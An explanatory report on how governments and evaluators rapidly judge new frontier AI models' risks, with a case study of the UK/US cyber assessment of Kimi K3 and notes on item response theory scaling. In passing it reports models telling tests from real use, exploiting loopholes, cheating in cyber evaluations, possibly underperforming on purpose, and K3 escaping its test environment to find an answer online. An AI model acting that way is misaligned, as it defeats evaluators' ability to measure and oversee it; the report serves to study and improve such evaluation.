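# Rapid Risk Assessment of New Frontier AI Models Before Full Evaluation Data Exist

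## What a rapid risk assessment of a new AI model is

A rapid risk assessment is a provisional judgement, as of a stated date, of how dangerous a new AI model is, issued before anyone has finished testing it. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Assessors mostly look for large dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act outside their operators' control. A full evaluation, meaning every test an evaluator would run given enough time and access, takes weeks or months, but governments, companies and the public want an answer within days because people may already be using the model.

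The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A rapid assessment records what the evidence supports on a given date, and how strongly, so that a better version can replace it later.

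### Evidence, judgement and action

Suppose a model completes a simulated break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. This result is evidence. The claim that the model could help a criminal break into small, badly defended firms is a judgement because it goes beyond the ten attempts, and it could be wrong even if the evaluators scored every attempt correctly. Asking the developer to delay the release is an action, and the decision to take it also depends on matters such as the downsides of a delay and who has the power to order one.

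Risk managers in other industries make similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating risk analysis (gathering information and estimating consequences and likelihood), risk evaluation (deciding whether the risk is acceptable under criteria fixed beforehand) and mitigation (reducing the risk until it is acceptable). The match is rough, because estimating a likelihood already takes judgement.

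The separation matters because evidence can exist for a long time without a public judgement. A former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The government then held the results for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. If this one participant's account is right, the testers were fast enough, but nobody outside the government had a rapid assessment they could use.

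### What evidence exists when

On release day, the main document is usually the developer's own report, often called a system card. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit a safety and security report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer has had the model longest and can test versions that outsiders never see, but it also has the most to gain from the release.

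Benchmark scores, which compare models on fixed sets of tasks, come next. Comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks are possible "within days", according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tests of the model as an agent take longer. Evaluators give it tools and leave it to work through a long task alone, for instance on a cyber range, a simulated network built to be attacked. The Forum allows from a few days to a couple of weeks for what it calls bottleneck assessments, which check whether a model has a particular skill that most would-be attackers need but now lack. That period starts when the testers receive the model, which for an outside body may not be until release day. Writing up the results takes more time. CAISI's fuller report on an open-weight Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*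 (2026), came out 22 days after the model did.

Uplift studies take even longer, typically months. Researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and measure how much better the first group does at a task such as a laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to models of similar ability. So in the first weeks after a release, any available uplift result will almost always be for an older model. Records of real use, such as incidents and detected misuse, also take months to build up, and by then the public has already been exposed to the risk being assessed.

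The quickest evidence to gather is also the least direct evidence of actual harm. Early results can also become outdated as users find better prompts and build better tools. Months after launch, a model may do things that nobody could get it to do in the first week.

### Why the data are missing

A rapid risk assessment depends first on access to the model. As of November 2026, outside evaluators see what companies choose to show them, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes, and legal requirements for independent auditing are developing slowly. Even generous access can come with conditions. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to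 approve what it published.

Sometimes the obstacle is practical. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the British and American government testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the Chinese model was hosted. Skilled people are also scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

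*Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes, and that faster release cycles leave less time to run them. A tight token budget also biases the result, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway looks weaker than it is. But a single run can be cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one cyber range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A hundred such runs would cost about $8,500, which a government can afford, so time and staff are probably the tighter limits for a test like this one.

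The last cause is that models become too capable for the tests to measure well. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task would take a human if the model can complete it with a given reliability. The method needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. AISI had the same problem with cyber tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them even with a tight token limit. Without the limit, AISI found time horizons "impossible to calculate". In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving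 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A low score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when tested without showing what it could do elsewhere.

### How little ten attempts show

The model that succeeded in two of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 55.6%. The exact binomial method, which gives these limits, assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is then C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of two or more successes is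 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%.

More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. Twenty successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 13% to 29%. Zero successes in ten attempts is less reassuring than it looks, because the interval still reaches 31%. A low success rate can still be dangerous. An attacker whose tool works 3% of the time, and who can make 100 independent attempts unnoticed, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's software for ending evaluations early accounts for this by requiring more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

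Comparisons between models are also uncertain. If a second model succeeds six times in ten, its success rate is three times the first model's, but two equally able models with eight successes between them would show a gap at least that large about one time in six. These figures account only for chance, not for whether the simulated network resembles a real one or whether the testers elicited the model's best performance.

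### Judging a new model by an old one

With so little data, assessors often ask whether a new model is more capable than one they already know, rather than how dangerous it is in absolute terms. The Frontier Model Forum calls this relative capability assessment. It can support a finding of acceptable risk if the new model scores consistently below a model already judged safe without safeguards. It can also do so if the new model scores about the same as a model that particular safeguards made safe, provided that the new model will have similar safeguards.

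AISI made such a comparison for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI concluded that it trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Readers who know what the older models could do learn a good deal from this conclusion, and AISI did not need to estimate the chance of any attack to reach it.

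The inference from "no more capable" to "no more dangerous" has several premises, and each can fail:

- The judgement about the older model was sound.
- The tests track the abilities that matter for harm. A model can match another on general science questions and still be better at one dangerous procedure.
- The testers drew out both models' abilities equally well. If the new model refused questions, or underperformed on purpose, its low score proves little.
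- The conditions of release are alike.

For an open-weight model, the last premise is the most likely to be false. Suppose the model scores the same as a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service, and the closed model was acceptable because its developer monitors use and bans abusers. That reason does not apply to the open-weight model, because nobody can impose the same monitoring on a downloaded copy.

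Relative assessment is also weakest for the models people most want to assess. When a model is far below a worrying level of ability, a modest rise in scores hardly matters, because even a large measurement error would still leave the model below that level. Near that level, a small rise on a benchmark could be a meaningful step towards danger, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. And if a model beats every predecessor, no older model can serve as an upper bound.

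### Capability, safeguards and risk

Capability is what someone can get a model to do by trying hard. Safeguards are measures that hinder misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or monitoring its users. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues adopt. A test score is evidence of capability, but it is not a probability of harm.

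A simplified formula shows the distance between them. The expected extra harm from one kind of misuse is roughly

*N* × *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *N* is the number of people in a position to attempt it, *a* the share who would try, *p*₁ and *p*₀ their chances of success with and without the model, and *H* the harm from one success. A cyber range gives some information about *p*₁, and only for a simulation; in AISI's ranges there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An uplift study comes closer to the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. Neither yields *N*, *a* or *H*. The Frontier Model Forum lists similar ingredients and concedes that the field has no agreed method for combining them.

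A very capable model behind strong safeguards may therefore pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can modify. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not amount to high risk, and that a model below the frontier may still have dangerous tendencies that general benchmarks miss.

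### False alarms and missed dangers

An early judgement can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. False alarms delay useful products and burden developers, and Vanschoren thinks the burden falls hardest on small ones. They probably also make the next warning less credible. A missed danger exposes people to preventable harm. When the only decision is whether to test further, the Frontier Model Forum considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so it accepts that developers may test more models than they need to.

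Whether to delay or restrict a release is less obvious. The decision depends on the harm from a false alarm (*F*), the harm from a missed danger (*M*) and the probability that the danger is real (*p*). If restriction would prevent the harm from the danger, it is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Nobody knows *F* and *M* precisely, but when *M* is much larger than *F*, an official can sensibly act on a danger that probably doesn't exist.

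Open weights change *M*. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can tighten its safeguards, cut off users or withdraw it, which puts some limit on the harm from an early mistake. With an open-weight model, as AISI explains, those options disappear permanently at release, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. The threshold should therefore be lower before an open release, since the developer can reverse a month's delay but not publication. Needless delay also does harm, because open models let people keep their data private and allow safety research that closed models do not. After release, a warning is mainly useful for giving defenders time to prepare.

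### Who does this now

No organisation yet does the whole job of gathering the evidence available in a new AI model's first days, publishing a judgement of its risk, and revising that judgement as better evidence comes in. AISI and CAISI test models and publish results for selected ones, sometimes quickly. Those results mostly cover capabilities and safeguards, and do not include an overall estimate of risk. METR depends on companies' consent. The *International AI Safety Report* draws together research from the whole field, but it has appeared about once a year and makes no policy recommendations. The EU's Code leaves the first assessment to the developer.

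## The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3, one week after release

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities on 23 July, four days before that deadline, when it could still have influenced the release of the weights, which cannot be reversed. The agencies worked this quickly by testing less. CAISI had taken about three times as long to complete its full assessment of GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities.

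UK AISI and CAISI found K3 "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" and above GLM-5.2. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks during the tests. Neither made a recommendation about the weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published them as promised, under a restrictive licence. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Criminals would probably ignore this condition, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that it does not cover internal use.

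### What ExploitBench measures

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a short description of a flaw, the patch that fixed it, the source code and debugging tools, and must then attack the unpatched version. The test therefore does not show whether a model can discover unknown flaws. It resembles an attack on people who have not yet updated their browsers. V8 is hard enough to exploit that Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

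The benchmark gives partial credit through 16 "flags", each marking one ability on the way to full control. Lee and Brumley's results from May 2026 show where earlier models stopped. For each stage, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached at least one of that stage's flags in three attempts. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model, and Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time.

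| Stage | Flags | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for instance by causing a crash | 3 | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Read or alter memory inside V8's protected area | 4 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Read or alter memory outside it | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Redirect the program's execution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

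A program checks each flag by running the model's exploit on a copy of V8 that the model cannot alter, with new random secrets each time. No person or language model has to judge the result, which suits a one-week deadline. The costs are also modest. Three attempts at each flaw, or 123 runs in total, would cost about $670 for Kimi K2.6 and $25,000 for Mythos Preview at the average prices in Lee and Brumley's study.

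K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Despite its score, K3 never broke into the browser engine. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard are the average share of flags a model reaches. If the agencies scored K3 in the same way, 32.2% is about five flags out of 16. A model would score 31% if it ran the faulty code and triggered the flaw every time, earning five flags, but got no further. K3 may not have had exactly this profile, since an average can combine good results on some flaws with poor ones on others.

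The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run code of their choice. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. By the exact binomial method, zero in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.6%. If K3 could fully exploit 3% of such flaws, it would still fail on all 41 about 29% of the time. These calculations treat the 41 flaws as a random sample of similar flaws, so the results do not apply to other software. V8 has unusually strong defences, and K3 may well do better against programs without them.

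The agencies did not name the leading models, and the gap depends heavily on which models are in that group. In Lee and Brumley's main set-up in May, none of the eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution. K3's zero in July therefore matched the public frontier's result on that measure two months earlier. Some of the difference between 0 and 20 may also come from safeguards, because the agencies tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

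### One completed attack in ten

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps for a full attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attack begins with reconnaissance and exploiting web applications, continues with stealing passwords and moving between machines, and ends with stealing data.

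K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean K3 did 17/32 of the work, and the gap between steps 17 and 28.5 is probably larger than it looks. AISI has also pointed out that a stalled attack does not show why the model stopped. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long task.

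K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average of 17 includes that attempt, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The four models that had completed the range in earlier tests were all closed, and the best two did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

One success in ten gives a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%, which is too wide to show whether K3 succeeds rarely or fairly dependably. The ten attempts are better evidence that K3 ranks below the best models. Two equally able models with eight successes between them would split them at least as unevenly as one and seven only about one time in 50. With seven successes, they would split them at least as unevenly as one and six about one time in 17.

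UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this result that K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success is enough to show that K3 can complete this range, however wide the interval. Extending the conclusion to real companies is a judgement, and the agencies themselves cautioned that the range has no defenders, no penalties for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that its designers put there. Many small firms also have no one watching their networks, but those networks weren't designed to contain such a path.

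### What "preliminary" meant

The agencies skipped some of their cyber tests because of K3's hosting. They also did not assess help with biological weapons or loss of control, and cyber results don't measure either. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on a common scale, using an approach inspired by item response theory, but K3's overall cyber score used only ExploitBench. The scores for the other models used more tasks from more areas.

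CAISI gave K3 a wider interval for this reason. This accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for their all being of one kind. If a model is poor at attacking browsers and good at moving through networks, a score based on browser flaws will underrate it, however many flaws the test contains. Later evidence suggests something like this may have happened with K3.

The set-up could also have held K3 back. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly, because it had not tuned the set-up to them. Lee and Brumley found that the effect of a set-up varies widely between models. When they added automatic prompts during an attempt, such as a reminder to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained access to V8's protected memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because of technical failures. Changing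 the set-up may therefore reverse the ranking of two models, although the gap between K3 and the leading US models was large enough to make that unlikely in their case.

The limit of 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones may have had the same effect. Three weeks before the K3 assessment, AISI had warned that readers should always interpret a result together with its computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

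Other errors make a model look better than it is. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that K3 got onto the internet during another firm's test and found the answer to its task there. A quick score can hide this kind of shortcut. The problem is general. Two days before the K3 assessment, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitBench's random secrets prevent a model from faking a working exploit, but they cannot show whether the model wrote the exploit or copied it. Somebody has to read the records of the attempts to find out, and a one-week assessment may not leave enough time for that.

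### How others summarised it

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continues to lead. The assessment covered only cyber abilities, so it cannot support a claim about AI models in general. AISI's one-sentence summary on its blog covered only cyber capability and the comparison with leading US closed models, leaving out the comparison with GLM-5.2.

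Shen was right that K3 trailed "far behind top American rivals", but this does not challenge Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models, as Shen suggested it did. Much of that anxiety concerns what anyone can download, and K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month, on both tests. K3's safeguards did not hinder the testing. For a decision about publishing weights, GLM-5.2 is a more useful comparison than the leading US models because it shows how much the release would add to what attackers already have. The US models are potentially more dangerous, but the public could use them only with their safeguards on.

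The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported both the completed attack and the absence of active defence. Its headline suggested that distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, might explain the gap. The agencies offered no explanation for the gap. TechInformed led with the completed attack and was the most careful of the three. It said the one success showed that K3 could finish the path under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack corporate networks.

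All these summaries used accurate figures. "Well behind" and "completes simulated network attack" are both fair headlines for the same document, but each alone would give readers a very different idea of the risk.

### The update and the missing full evaluation

The agencies updated the assessment on 12 August without saying what they had changed. They had already edited it on 23 July, about five and a half hours after it first appeared. Neither edit seems to have changed the main results. The ExploitBench scores, the count of full exploits and the sentence about small enterprise systems are the same in press reports of 24 July as in the August version. But nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the August update corrected a typing error or withdrew a caveat. Updates to a provisional judgement should list what changed, because people may already have acted on the earlier version.

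In July, AISI said it intended to test K3 more fully, on the same basis as GLM-5.2, once the weights were public. That would have meant running 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts each, testing K3 on AISI's cyber ranges, and probably estimating how many months it trailed the leading closed models. AISI's blog listed no such evaluation by 25 November, so the preliminary assessment was still its latest published evaluation of K3 four months later. AISI may have run the tests without publishing them, as it did with some open models in 2025.

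Outside government, the security testing company Irregular used the published weights to run K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended research into flaws in real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage.

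Irregular, a separate evaluator, used different tests and ranked the models in the same order as the July assessment. It also found that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete chain of attack, and substantially more reliable over long tasks than earlier open models. An overall score based on browser flaws could not capture these abilities. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026. K3 began to solve them within months, although a first solve does not make it equal to those models. Irregular thought the gap might be shrinking on some long tasks.

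### K3.1 Pro and the life of an assessment

In late October 2026, about 100 days after K3's release, Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro. The announcement on its Kimi site describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model already trained on a huge body of data and trains it further on particular kinds of task. Moonshot relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

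K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The company removed cyber-related data from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, so the filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points and left about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This is probably because exploitation draws on general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and recovering from errors, which any serious training in programming will improve.

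The internal test is separate from ExploitBench, and K3's similar scores on the two are a coincidence. The result shows how much the hacking ability of one set of weights can change in three months, but not that K3.1 Pro had caught up with the leading closed models. Other scores gave little indication of how large the change was. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, about five points above K3's 55.95%.

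The July tests estimated K3's score with its existing weights, so they cannot set an upper limit on how well it could score after further training. After an open release, the danger depends on the highest score that malicious users could reach by training the model further with the computing power they have. That score is at least as high as K3's current one, since they can use the weights unchanged, but the tests give no information about how much higher it could be. A low success rate may even be a warning, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with, and a model that completes an attack once in ten attempts already supplies them.

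Moonshot has computing power and expertise that criminals lack, so K3.1 Pro does not prove that an outsider could have made the same improvement. But Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, which means outsiders would not have to repeat the work. They would only have to undo the filtering, and how hard that is remains uncertain. When AISI studied the same kind of safeguard in open protein models, it found that filtering worked but that further training might undo it.

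The July judgement still stands for the one set of weights and the one set-up it covered, and Irregular's later tests agree with it. It was a poor guide to what Moonshot's open models could do by the autumn. The agencies had not offered it as a forecast, but a reader could easily have used it as one, because neither the title nor the findings gave a date or an event after which somebody should test again. The release of a further-trained version would be a natural choice.

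Moonshot's rule for such releases has a similar weakness. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The best closed models set that frontier, so it rises as they improve. The rule would therefore let Moonshot publish a model next year that it would have to hold back today, even if defenders were no better at stopping attacks that used it.

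## Comparing models on different tests, as in the US assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the same cyber scale as models tested on several other benchmarks, although K3's score came from ExploitBench alone. Evaluators rarely run a new model on the same tests as its predecessors, because they drop tests that have become too easy, add harder ones and run out of time. CAISI's December 2025 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking listed scores on eight benchmarks, only four of which were still in CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May. Averaging each model's scores would be unfair, because a model given harder tests would get a lower average for the same ability.

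In 2026 CAISI compared models that had taken different tests by adapting item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. IRT estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so a good result on hard tasks counts for more than the same result on easy ones.

### Ability minus difficulty

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3 to 1. The simplest form of IRT assumes that the logarithm of these odds equals the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

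ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves that task half the time. The formula uses log-odds because a probability must be between 0 and 1, while ability minus difficulty can be any number.

If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, subtracting one equation from the other removes the difficulty and leaves θ₁ − θ₂ as the difference between their log-odds. The stronger model's odds are therefore the same multiple of the weaker model's odds on every task. This lets evaluators compare models that attempted different tasks, but it is a strong assumption because it rules out any task on which the generally weaker model does better.

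Many versions of IRT add a third quantity, discrimination (α), which measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds become α(θ − δ). Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has low discrimination, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has high discrimination. A benchmark like ARC-AGI is very informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but almost useless for the rest, which score close to 0% or 100%.

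CAISI leaves discrimination out, citing the simpler model's "strong predictive performance". Leaving it out also makes the scale easier to read, because with discrimination in the formula, the same gap in ability would multiply the odds by different amounts on different tasks.

### Why models must share tasks

Evaluators can't observe a model's ability or a task's difficulty directly, so they estimate both from a grid of results, with models down the side and tasks along the top. Many of the cells are empty. A computer starts with a guess for every ability and difficulty, calculates how probable the recorded passes and failures would be if those guesses were right, and adjusts all the numbers together until they fit the results as well as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applies a similar method to average benchmark scores instead of results on single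 tasks. Fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks took a few seconds, with scores in only about a fifth of the cells.

The empty cells don't prevent a comparison as long as enough models link the tests by taking more than one. Suppose an old model solves 50% of test A and a middling one solves 75%. The middling model solves 25% of test B and a new model solves 50%. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, the middling model has three times the old model's odds of solving a task, and the new model has three times the middling model's. The new model should then have nine times the old model's odds on either test, so it should solve 90% of test A, which it never took.

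Without the middling model, we could not compare models that took different tests, because we could raise the difficulty of test B by any amount, raise the ability of every model that took it by the same amount, and predict the same scores. Having too few results that link the tests is nearly as bad. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, but so few results connect its data to the public data that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

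Even a well-linked grid of scores determines only relative positions on the scale, so someone has to choose the zero point. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, a rule that would have excluded K3's cyber score.

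The newest tests are the hardest to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of recent benchmarks because almost every model so far has done badly on them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard software was built for human exams, while AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test takers, whose abilities may bunch together. CAISI's fits used 35 models, so the difficulty estimate for any one task is based on at most 35 models.

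### Odds and probabilities

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead multiplies them by 10 and a 200-point lead by about 3.2.

Multiplying the odds is different from multiplying the probability. A model that solves a task 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points it would have odds of 10 to 1 and would succeed 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. Its probability of success has not even doubled. The effect depends on where the model starts:

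| Starting probability | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A caption in The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 wrongly described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That is roughly right for tasks a model almost never solves, but a tenfold jump is impossible for any task it already solves more than 10% of the time. If a model already succeeds 90% of the time, gaining 400 points cuts its failure rate from 10% to about 1%, which may matter a great deal to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed.

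### DeepSeek V4 Pro after one week

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announced V4 Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026 and published its weights, according to SemiAnalysis. CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 1 May and updated it the next day. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

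CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. The table gives the resulting shares, with the three maths tests averaged into one row.

| Benchmark | Share | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
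| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Three maths tests | 20% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| CAISI's scale, in points | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. V4's 95% interval overlapped with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 749 ± 46.

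CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A setup mistake, such as a setting that cuts off the model's reasoning, could make a good model look poor, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This check is quick and sensible, but GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so matching the score gives little assurance about the tests on which V4 had to work as an agent, with tools and a limited number of tokens.

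### Filling in a missing score

V4's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction. V4 attempted only some of the benchmark's 285 tasks, and CAISI used item response theory (IRT) to estimate V4's score on the full set.

Other models' results show how hard each task is, and V4's results on the tasks it attempted show its ability. The formula then gives the probability that V4 would solve each remaining task, and averaging over all 285 tasks gives the score. Suppose a model solves 50 of the 100 tasks it attempts, and the other 185 are 200 points harder. It should solve about 24% of those, or 44 tasks, for a total of 94 out of 285. Its estimated score is therefore 33%, and the raw 50% would overstate its performance on the full set.

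Imputation can work with little data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes predicting models' scores on eight safety benchmarks from 1–3% of the questions, although that study had data from 192 models to estimate how hard the questions were. The prediction goes wrong if the skipped tasks need a skill that the attempted ones did not. Imputation also adds no evidence about the model, so treating the imputed 32% as a full set of results would count the attempted tasks twice.

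CAISI marked the score as imputed but did not say how large the subset was or how it chose the tasks. When it reprinted the score in July, it gave no margin of error, though almost every other entry in the table had one. V4's overall interval was no wider than GPT-5.5's, so either the subset was large or the interval doesn't fully reflect the missing tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and the word "probably"

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A week later, Axios reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI fitted the cyber scale separately, using only cyber tests. This time, CAISI named comparable older models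 in its headline findings but did not say how many months behind GLM-5.2 was.

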